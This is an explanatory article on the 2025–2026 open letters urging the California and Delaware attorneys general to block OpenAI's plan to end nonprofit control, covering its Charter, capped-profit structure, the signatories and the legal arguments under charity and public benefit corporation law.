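# Open letters to the California and Delaware attorneys general about OpenAI's restructuring, 2025–2026

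## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the officials who supervise it, 2015–2024

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it added a business, which the charity controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that arrangement. Four months later, the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees, AI researchers, legal scholars and nonprofit groups. Further letters and reports appeared up to September 2026. In the meantime OpenAI changed its plan, and the two attorneys general allowed the new version on conditions. Much of the dispute depends on the promises OpenAI's founders wrote into the charity's legal documents, and on the role of state attorneys general, who are among the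 few able to enforce a charity's purpose.

### The purpose of 2015 and the Charter

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs. The founders expected AI to eventually match people at almost every intellectual task, though they could not say when. They wanted a leading laboratory to exist by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. They also saw Google as a rival, which owned DeepMind, then the foremost AI laboratory. In a May 2015 email, Altman wrote that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop such AI first. Backers pledged $1 billion, and OpenAI later said it had received about $137 million in cash, along with computing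 credits.

The charity's legal name is OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025), referred to below as "the nonprofit". Its certificate of incorporation, commonly called the articles, dates from 8 December 2015. A copy is in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the nonprofit filed to register as a charity in California. Its original purpose was to fund research, development and distribution of AI technology, and to open-source that technology "when applicable". Under the certificate, the nonprofit does not exist for anyone's private gain, its property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, and if it ever closes, any remaining assets must go to another charity or to a government for public use.

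In April 2020 OpenAI rewrote the purpose clause and removed the promise about open-source technology. The nonprofit's purpose is now "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which everyone in the dispute calls the mission. A coalition of California charities and labour groups later objected to the removal in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), arguing that donors had given money under the old wording. Hedley and colleagues accepted the 2020 wording and based their case on it.

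OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Its mission concerns how AGI turns out for people and does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself, as Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2019 interview.

In 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of the principles by which it pursues its mission. The Charter commits OpenAI to try to build safe AGI itself, and to count the mission as fulfilled if its work helps somebody else do so. Under the Charter, OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity. (A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act for the people or purpose they serve and not for themselves.) OpenAI also feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions. In what has become known as the stop-and-assist commitment,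 it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The commitment matters so much in the letters because a company that puts its investors first has little reason to make it. It is also loosely worded. Under the Charter, OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was value-aligned and how close it had come to building AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new statement of principles without the promise, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*.

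### The capped-profit company of 2019

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the strongest AI systems were those that used the most computing power. They estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion, far more than they could hope to raise in donations, and the nonprofit could not sell shares because its articles forbid it to have any. To get around these limits, OpenAI (2019) announced on 11 March a new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Most of the staff, then around 100 people, moved to it.

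OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work and share in the profits. The nonprofit was the general partner, through a manager company it wholly owned, and investors and employees were the limited partners. All the limited partners signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial interest in the partnership at any time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

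Under the cap, each investor agreed in advance on a maximum return, expressed as a multiple of the money invested, and any profit beyond it went to the nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first round of investors. TechCrunch gave the example at the time of an investor who puts in $10 million, whose return would be capped at $1 billion. If that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. If it earned $600 million, sixty times the original investment, the investor would keep all of it.

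So the cap has no effect unless the company succeeds on a scale that hardly any company has reached. The first round raised a little over $100 million, and its investors could take out more than $10 billion before the nonprofit received any of their share. For this reason, the San Francisco Foundation's coalition said the cap might be "entirely theoretical." OpenAI expected AGI to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff, in which case nearly all the money would go to the nonprofit. The two views differ only over how likely AGI is. For people who take AGI seriously, as most of the letter's signatories do, the right to everything above the cap could be the most valuable thing the nonprofit owns.

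The often-quoted cap of 100 times an investor's money applied only to the first round. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion later that year, was not part of that round, and OpenAI had said from the start that it expected lower multiples in later ones. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that gathers the public evidence, reports that Altman described the multiple as "single digits" by 2021. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change. Microsoft's full terms are not public. The coalition's petition, relying on press accounts, put them at 75% of profits until Microsoft had recovered its $13 billion, then 49% up to a limit of about $92 billion, or roughly seven times its money. Until then, the nonprofit would receive 2%.

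OpenAI gave a safety reason for the cap as well as a distributive one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that without a limit, the company would have an incentive to chase value "without bound" and might release something catastrophically dangerous. As a further protection, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the whole arrangement kept OpenAI to its long-term mission, and that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, "not OpenAI investors".

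On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and the entire staff. Employees, who had a share sale coming up at a valuation of $86 billion, threatened to resign in large numbers. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had reportedly voted to dismiss him had left the board. Public Citizen (2024), a consumer-advocacy group in Washington, described this as a fight between the charity and its own business, which the business won. It granted that the board's original motive was unclear, and that staff "assuredly appreciated" Altman's leadership quite apart from the money. These points make it less clear that investors overruled the charity, but the episode is still good evidence that the board's power to dismiss a chief executive was weaker in practice than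 in law.

### Why attorneys general supervise charities

An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, who heads its department of justice and goes to court on the public's behalf. Rob Bonta was California's attorney general and Kathy Jennings was Delaware's when OpenAI's restructuring plan came up for review.

The attorney general supervises charities because they have no owners. If the directors of an ordinary company betray its shareholders, the shareholders can sue. A charity has only beneficiaries, who are often a group too large and vague to act for itself, such as a whole town or everyone with a certain disease. OpenAI is the extreme case, because the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries.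 The leading Delaware case, *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), leaves it to the attorney general to protect them and holds that people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

California law sets similar limits through the idea of a charitable trust. When a charity accepts money for a declared purpose, the law treats that money, and whatever the charity builds with it, as held in trust for that purpose. The directors may not divert it, even to another good cause. The state's Government Code makes the attorney general primarily responsible for supervising such trusts and ensuring that charities follow their articles. The attorney general can order people to testify under oath and produce their books, and can ask a court to dissolve a nonprofit that has failed to carry out its purposes. When the health insurer Blue Cross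 of California moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, the state used its authority over charities to require it to give more than $3.2 billion to health foundations.

Delaware and California both have a say in OpenAI's case because the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware but has always had its headquarters in California and built up its assets there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal matters, such as its bylaws and the duties of its directors. California's charity statute also covers out-of-state corporations that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. On this basis, the coalition argued in its petition that California had the stronger claim over the assets, whatever Delaware might decide about the corporation. The two attorney general's offices did not contest the point with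 each other and coordinated their work on OpenAI's plan.

### The plan of December 2024

On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it planned to turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its founding documents. OpenAI proposed to name its mission as that benefit.

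Suppose that delaying a new AI model for six months would make it safer but cost investors $5 billion. The directors of a charity that exists to make AGI go well may consider the $5 billion only so far as the money would serve that purpose. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must balance the loss to shareholders against the gain in safety. An attorney general can take a charity's directors to court for neglecting its purpose, whereas in a PBC, as Hedley and colleagues pointed out, the right to sue over the balance belongs to shareholders, who have every reason to favour profit. OpenAI now describes the form more favourably, writing in *Our structure* that such a company "is required to advance its stated mission", whereas in 2024 it used the word "balance" to describe the requirement.

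Under the plan, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up its control and hold shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. Those shares would fund the nonprofit's own leadership and staff, and charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". OpenAI promised that the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

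OpenAI said it was restructuring because it once again needed more money than it had imagined, and that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares instead of custom-made profit rights with a ceiling. It was already under pressure to restructure. In October 2024 it had raised $6.6 billion on terms that reportedly gave it two years to become a for-profit business, or the investment would turn into debt. OpenAI later confirmed in a court filing that some investors could withdraw their money with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. It also complained that under the existing arrangement its board could not directly consider the interests of those who paid for the work, and the nonprofit could not easily do anything except control the business.

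OpenAI could in principle have addressed investors' objection to the profit cap by lifting the cap and leaving the nonprofit in charge. It did not explain in its announcement why simpler shares also required the nonprofit to give up control, and the signatories of the April letter emphasized that omission in their legal argument.

Officials had begun scrutinizing OpenAI before the announcement. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024. CalMatters (2025) reported that the California attorney general's office asked OpenAI on 6 December how it intended to move assets out of the charity.

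Other groups had also written to Bonta by then. In January 2024, Public Citizen asked him to investigate whether California should dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to another charity. In its fourth letter, that September, it valued the nonprofit's controlling interest at $30 billion or more and asked for limits on for-profit control of AGI. On 9 April 2025, more than 50 California nonprofit and labour organisations petitioned Bonta to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charitable assets and transfer them to an independent nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation was one of the group's leading voices, and its chief executive, Fred Blackwell, told KQED that the group was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit" so long as the assets were properly accounted for. Fortune wrote that the main difference between this petition and the open letter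 that followed later that month was that the coalition wanted a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up, while the letter's signatories wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

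## The April 2025 letter: who wrote it and who signed

Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi, Nathan Calvin and Tyler Whitmer are the first four signatories listed on *Not for Private Gain*. Hedley, a lawyer by training, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. He had recently left a job in AI policy at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Gandhi was political director of Encode AI, an advocacy group where Calvin also worked. Whitmer was a partner at the law firm Quinn Emanuel for many years and then founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit.

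*OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in the newsletter Obsolete, credits Hedley, Gandhi and Whitmer with writing most of the letter. Lovely disclosed some ties to them. He had worked for Longview as a media consultant in 2022, and he held a post at the Omidyar Network, which funds Encode.

They sent the letter, about 25 pages long, to Bonta and Jennings on Thursday 17 April 2025. On 23 April they published it on a website of the same name and shared it with the nonprofit's board, which would have to approve any restructuring. The May update to *Not for Private Gain* refers to "our letter of April 17", and Lovely gives the same date, but some reports get it slightly wrong. AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025), published on 23 April, says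 the group sent the letter "this week".

In an interview recorded that May for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin*, Whitmer said the group wrote to the two attorneys general because they have "very direct oversight" of OpenAI so long as a nonprofit runs it. Before the letter, opponents who wanted the nonprofit to keep control had mostly tried to make their case in court.

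### The former employees' brief in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left it in 2018 and now runs a rival company, xAI. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of betraying the founding mission, and asked a federal court in California to block the restructuring. On 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its plan, Encode filed a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) supporting his request. An amicus curiae, or friend of the court, is an outsider who offers the judge information or argument. The court accepted Encode's brief, but in March 2025 it declined to block the restructuring while the lawsuit continued.

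On 11 April, six days before the letter went out, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who also signed the letter, represented them. Eugene Volokh, another law professor, disclosed on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that he was local counsel. The twelve were Steven Adler, Rosemary Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. Most had worked in AI safety, alignment research or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

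The former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had drawn them to work there. If the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, they wrote in a passage quoted by NBC San Diego, "that would fundamentally violate its mission". Formally, the brief supported only Musk's opposition to OpenAI and Microsoft's request that the judge dismiss his claims. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) presented it as support for his case in general.

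Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, added a three-page declaration containing the harshest accusations. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about his role in making departing staff sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company. Markov had come to see the Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent". OpenAI did not respond directly to these accusations. Markov by then worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he kept much of his life's savings in OpenAI shares and told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

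In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, issued on 1 May, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused the twelve former employees permission to file their brief. She explained in a footnote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal questions before her. At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge asks only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a legal wrong, so evidence about what OpenAI had told its staff was of little use to her. Timing may also explain why Encode had received permission. Encode's brief arrived when the court was deciding whether to block the restructuring, the question it addressed, as a forum commentator who writes as TFD pointed out in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*. Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether the former employees were right, and in the same order she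 allowed several of Musk's claims to proceed, including fraud and breach of charitable trust.

Facts of this kind are more useful to an attorney general, who can investigate them. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the charity's purpose. Much of his case concerned promises that he said OpenAI had made to him personally as a donor, and Gonzalez Rogers held that he had no standing to sue on the nonprofit's behalf. Obsolete reported that in mid-April Bonta's office turned down Musk's request to sue in the name of the State of California, noting his apparent financial interest in OpenAI's assets through xAI.

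The letter asked Bonta and Jennings to act on their own authority, whatever the outcome of Musk's lawsuit. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher and Nobel laureate, who signed the letter, said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk". Hedley told AP News that some signatories supported the lawsuit, while others were "understandably cynical" about it because Musk has his own AI company.

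Still, Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry signed both the brief and the letter, and Lessig took part in both. Hedley and colleagues cited the brief in a footnote. Encode had earlier supported Musk's request to block the restructuring. The signatories were independent of Musk in that they asked different officials for a different remedy, but not all of them had rejected his lawsuit.

### The signatories

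The letter's published list has 37 entries, made up of 35 people and two organisations. Hedley belongs to two of the groups below and is counted in the table as a lead author.

| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Lead authors (4) | Page Hedley, Sunny Gandhi, Nathan Calvin, Tyler Whitmer |
| Other former OpenAI employees (9) | Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon, Anish Tondwalkar |
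| Scholars of law and corporate governance (8) | Lucian Bebchuk and Lawrence Lessig (Harvard), Anu Bradford and Katharina Pistor (Columbia), Samuel Brunson (Loyola University Chicago), Michael Dorff (UCLA), Marc Rotenberg (Georgetown), Kevin Werbach (Wharton) |
| Economists (3) | Oliver Hart (Harvard), Joseph Stiglitz (Columbia), Luigi Zingales (Chicago) |
| AI researchers outside OpenAI (3) | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto), Margaret Mitchell (Hugging Face), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
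| Civil society groups and other individuals (10) | Center for Humane Technology, The Tech Oversight Project, Arturo Béjar, Jennifer Gibson, Jason Green-Lowe, Sam Hiner, Ed Howard, Joan F. Neal, Christabel Randolph, Reed Schuler |

The ten former employees worked at OpenAI at various times between 2017 and 2024, so they could speak from experience about its promises and conduct. Seven left in 2024, so they are better witnesses to OpenAI's earlier promises than to how its board settled on the plan it announced that December. Hedley told AP News that he had watched OpenAI increasingly cut corners on safety testing and rush out products to get ahead of competitors. He expected the new structure to strengthen the incentive to rush, and said "there will no longer be anybody really who can tell them not to".

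Tondwalkar, a software engineer who had left OpenAI the previous year, singled out the stop-and-assist commitment as a safeguard that could "vanish overnight" in a for-profit company. Stiennon, an engineer at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, said, "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed." He credited the company with putting a nonprofit with a duty to humanity in charge, and said this duty "precludes giving up that control".

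The legal scholars added authority to the letter's argument about directors' duties and who can enforce them. Bebchuk is a leading scholar of corporate governance, Dorff has written a book on public benefit corporations (PBCs), and Brunson works on tax and nonprofit law. Most of the others are better known for their work on corporations, regulation or technology than on charities, so their signatures carry more weight on how a PBC would behave than on the details of charitable trust law. In a June 2025 article, *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, Dorff and Whitmer called AGI a "contested concept" and noted that experts disagree even about whether anyone can build it. The legal case did not require agreement on such questions, because a charity whose stated purpose concerns AGI has to pursue that purpose either way.

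Hart and Stiglitz both hold the Nobel prize in economics, and Hart's work is closely relevant to the dispute. He won in 2016 for contract theory, and his best-known research starts from the fact that no contract can cover every situation. The right to decide what happens in the situations a contract leaves out is therefore very valuable. The power to decide how to use a technology that does not yet exist is a clear example. Hart's statement did not go into theory: "The proposed governance change is dangerous and should be resisted."

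Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, argued that OpenAI did not need to restructure at all. In a statement that Obsolete published, he wrote that a cap of 100 times the capital invested "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds", so the reason for moving control must be to escape the duty to benefit humanity. Later investors had accepted much lower caps, which weakens his argument. OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion since October 2024 while the nonprofit was still in charge, which supports it. But investors could reportedly demand most of that money back if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines, the earliest of which was at the end of 2025, so it is unclear how much they would have invested if they had not expected OpenAI to restructure.

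Hinton, Mitchell and Russell could speak with authority about how much was at stake. The case against a charity selling control of an AGI business, however good the price, is much stronger if AGI may prove extremely powerful and dangerous. If AGI were an ordinary product, the charity might reasonably sell for a good price and spend the proceeds on something else. Hinton, whose research laid much of the groundwork for today's AI, had resigned from Google in May 2023 so that he could warn freely that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. He won the 2024 Nobel prize in physics and is one of three laureates who signed the letter. He said in his statement that he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to carry it out "instead of enriching their investors".

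The civil society signatories had less to add on charity law or AGI, but they widened the letter's support. Howard came from a children's advocacy institute, Neal from a Catholic social justice lobby and Hiner from an alliance of young people. Béjar had led work on user protection at Facebook. Bonta and Jennings are elected officials, and advocacy groups speak for members of the public whom professors and engineers do not represent. The lead authors sought far broader backing that August, when they helped organise a letter with more than 100 signatories, according to Encode (2025).

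### Conflicting press reports

News stories disagreed about how many former OpenAI employees signed. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine and named them all, but left out Hedley. AP News gave the correct total of ten, "Hedley and nine other ex-OpenAI workers", which matches the published list.

SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General to block for-profit* (2025) made a more serious mistake. The technology news site said the signatories included three AI researchers (Yoshua Bengio, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind) and 11 OpenAI staff, four of them anonymous current employees. The letter's list of signatories includes none of these three researchers and no current OpenAI employees.

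The names and numbers SiliconANGLE gave match an older letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). Its signatories included Kumar, Nanda, seven former OpenAI employees and four anonymous current ones, and Bengio endorsed it. SiliconANGLE also quoted a sentence about AI companies' "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", which Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* had quoted from it in June 2024. The older letter asked AI companies to let their staff raise concerns about risks without fear of retaliation, and did not concern the restructuring. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Hinton and Russell signed or endorsed both letters, which may be why the site confused them.

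The mistake matters because open opposition from people still working at OpenAI would have been a much stronger signal. The 2025 letter had none.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the letter in a statement that Goldman printed. The spokesperson said "Our nonprofit will be strengthened" and that any changes to the structure would be "in service of ensuring the broader public can benefit from AI". The business would become a public benefit corporation like Anthropic and xAI, though the spokesperson said those companies "do not support a nonprofit". The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's nonprofit would grow as the for-profit company grew.

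OpenAI had made the same argument all month. In a court filing against Musk on 9 April, OpenAI (2025) denied that it planned to "convert" from a nonprofit into a business, since the nonprofit would continue to exist and be well funded. Two days later it answered the former employees' brief by saying that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere". Hedley and colleagues had objected that the nonprofit would no longer control the company building AGI, and OpenAI's reply did not address this. They had not claimed that the nonprofit would close or run short of money. The comparison with Anthropic and xAI did not answer their objection either, because the signatories had accepted that a commercial company might in principle build AGI responsibly, but argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard.

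The spokesperson also pointed to a commission that OpenAI had announced on 2 April to advise on the nonprofit's future charitable work in fields including health, education and scientific discovery. *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit* (Goldman, 2025) had reported on the commission's advisers on 17 April, the day the letter went to the attorneys general. The commission's advice on philanthropy would not settle who would control the technology.

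OpenAI's statement wrongly described Anthropic as a company "where some of these former employees now work". The letter's organisers replied that none of the former OpenAI employees who had signed worked there. OpenAI had used the same words on 11 April about the twelve who filed the brief, one of whom was Markov, an Anthropic researcher. It seems to have reused the line for a different group.

Neither attorney general's office replied when Obsolete asked for comment. Bonta's office had said it could not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

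## The April 2025 letter: six safeguards and the legal argument for them

In May 2023, Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI's structure kept it to its mission. He cited the nonprofit's control, its directors' duty to the mission, a majority of independent directors, capped profits, and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. In *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley and colleagues reworked this list into six safeguards, adding the stop-and-assist commitment from OpenAI's Charter. They argued that all six were in place in April 2025 and that OpenAI's December 2024 plan put all of them in doubt.

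| Safeguard | Would it survive the December 2024 plan? |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | No |
| OpenAI's leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | No |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns everything above it | Reportedly not |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Not by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Unknown |

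OpenAI's announcements made the first two losses clear. For the other four, the signatories relied on press reports, OpenAI's silence, or the ordinary rule that a company owns what it makes.

### How the safeguards worked

Putting the mission above profit required the nonprofit's directors to run the whole organisation for humanity's benefit, even if the business never made money. In a PBC, directors would also have to weigh shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI could have chosen that form in 2019. Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure* pointed out that Delaware's PBC law was nearly six years old by then. Hedley and colleagues found a 2019 Hacker News comment in which Brockman explained the choice by saying that OpenAI had needed "to custom-write rules", including a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control for the nonprofit.

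The signatories counted enforcement as a separate safeguard because a duty to the mission means little unless someone can enforce it. Bonta and Jennings could take the nonprofit's directors to court for neglecting the mission, and those directors controlled everything OpenAI did. After the restructuring, the two officials could still have supervised the nonprofit, but it would have been a grant-making charity that owned shares in an AI company. The PBC's directors would have decided what to build and when to release it.

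OpenAI had not said what would happen to the profit cap. Hedley and colleagues cited reports that recent investors had made their funding conditional on its removal, and warned of a "massive reallocation of wealth" from humanity to shareholders. They noted that Altman had defended the cap in 2021 as a safety measure. He said OpenAI had been "very nervous about" the incentive for unlimited profit, because nobody should want to maximise profit indefinitely with such powerful systems.

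An independent majority on the board mattered because directors who own part of a business have a reason to favour it over the charity. OpenAI had not publicly committed to such a majority for the PBC. Press reports conflicted on whether Altman would receive shares in the new company. He denied a rumour that he would get 7%.

Ownership of AGI is separate from the profits it earns. If OpenAI built AGI under the existing structure, the nonprofit would control it, and Microsoft would have no right to it. The nonprofit could offer people subsidised access, or even hand the technology to a government. In the restructured company, AGI would presumably belong to the PBC and its investors. The signatories cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Microsoft had also discussed ending the restriction on Microsoft's access. The safeguard takes effect only once someone decides that a particular system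 counts as AGI, a weakness the signatories did not discuss.

Altman said in a 2023 interview that nonprofit control allowed OpenAI to stop competing and help another project. A PBC could repeat the stop-and-assist commitment, but Hedley and colleagues thought it "could easily abandon" the promise without a mission-related reason. The commitment was probably the weakest of the six safeguards even under nonprofit control, since OpenAI alone would judge when it applied. But a charity that broke it would have to explain to an attorney general how doing so served humanity.

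### Why the signatories thought the plan was unlawful

The legal argument starts from the wording of the nonprofit's articles. Courts in both states read a corporation's articles much as they read a contract. Delaware courts follow the plain meaning if there is one, while California courts also consider outside evidence that supports a reasonable reading. Since the mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, not for OpenAI to build it, OpenAI could not justify the plan merely by showing that it would help the company build AGI sooner.

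Hedley and colleagues then turned to *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a family foundation that Fred M. Kirby set up in 1931. By 1985 its directors were his grandson Fred and Fred's three siblings. Most of the foundation's wealth was in shares of Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired and in which all four siblings personally held large stakes. A tax law required the foundation to sell most of those shares, and it exchanged them with Alleghany for shares in American Express. Charles Oberly, Delaware's attorney general, argued that the directors had conflicts of interest and that the deal was unfair to the charity.

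The court recognised that a charity's directors owe a special duty to its purpose, and it limited what they may do. A step is *ultra vires*, meaning it exceeds the corporation's legal powers, if it poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to that purpose or puts the charity's property at risk. In a footnote, the court said that if disinterested directors approved a deal that clearly threatened a charity's purpose, their approval would not be legally binding.

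To apply this rule to OpenAI, the signatories had to show that giving up control was such a threat. They argued that the nonprofit could not give up control over how AGI is developed and still pursue its purpose. If so, the board had no power to approve the plan, however carefully or honestly it had decided, and the attorneys general could block the plan on behalf of the public.

*Oberly* is less helpful to them than this rule suggests. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the attorney general, finding that the foundation had received a fair price and negotiated properly. It refused to apply the strict rules that govern trustees, preferring "the far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law", and it warned that courts may not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's decisions that are valid on their face. The footnote about disinterested directors dealt with a situation that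 had not arisen in the case, so it is guidance and not a binding ruling. In the same footnote, the court added that if independent directors approve a deal, the attorney general has to prove the case against it.

However, the Kirby foundation could support almost any religious, charitable, scientific, literary or educational cause, and the court said it was in the "business" of holding investments and giving away the profits. Exchanging one set of shares for another of similar value did not affect that work. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, had one specific purpose and controlled a company that was trying to build the technology named in that purpose. The Delaware judges asked whether the exchange affected the charity's purpose, and a court that asked the same about OpenAI's plan would have found it much harder to approve.

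The most doubtful step in the argument is the prediction that losing nonprofit control would harm the mission. Hedley and colleagues allowed in a footnote that a commercial company might build AGI responsibly, but added that OpenAI had benefited from its charitable promise and should not escape it under the kind of pressure the structure was meant to resist. The concession makes the argument fairer, since it does not condemn every commercial AI laboratory, but OpenAI's lawyers could also use it. A court would need evidence that OpenAI, under the proposed terms, was likely to build AGI less responsibly. The signatories had enough to justify a thorough investigation, but they could not be sure of winning in court.

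They also argued that no sale price could make up for losing control. A charity must spend its money on its own purpose, and the health, education and science projects that OpenAI proposed, however worthwhile, would not ensure that AGI benefits humanity. The signatories compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 so that it could pursue other good works. Money might in theory buy influence over AGI, but they thought it could no longer buy as much as the nonprofit already had. They cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate company, and the court held that even a premium for control would be inadequate. (That ruling concerned a trust and does not bind courts in Delaware or California.) Dorff, the law professor who signed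 the letter, had similarly told Engadget that he was unsure "any number" would let the nonprofit do its job without control. Lovely suggested in Obsolete that a truly independent nonprofit with $150 billion might achieve more by lobbying for binding safeguards on every company, since rivals could overtake OpenAI if it slowed down for safety. This is a good objection to the claim that no price could be enough, but it does not justify OpenAI's plan, because the separate nonprofit in that plan had "no explicit connection to AI safety or security", according to a November 2025 update from Not for Private Gain.

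### What the law requires of a PBC

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* sets the rules for PBCs. Section 365 requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public benefit, but does not specify how much weight each should have. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people meant to receive the public benefit. OpenAI's public benefit would be its mission and the beneficiaries would be everyone, so nobody could sue simply as a member of the public.

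Section 367 allows only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, to enforce the balance. OpenAI was worth about $300 billion in April 2025, so 2% would have cost roughly $6 billion. If the company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold would fall to $2 million in shares, which some individual employees and many investment funds could meet.

Even those shareholders would struggle to win. Under Section 365's safe harbour, directors satisfy their duties if they have informed themselves, have no personal interest in the decision, and do not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The Delaware Code also lets a company shield directors from damages for getting the balance wrong, unless they had a conflict of interest or its certificate provides otherwise.

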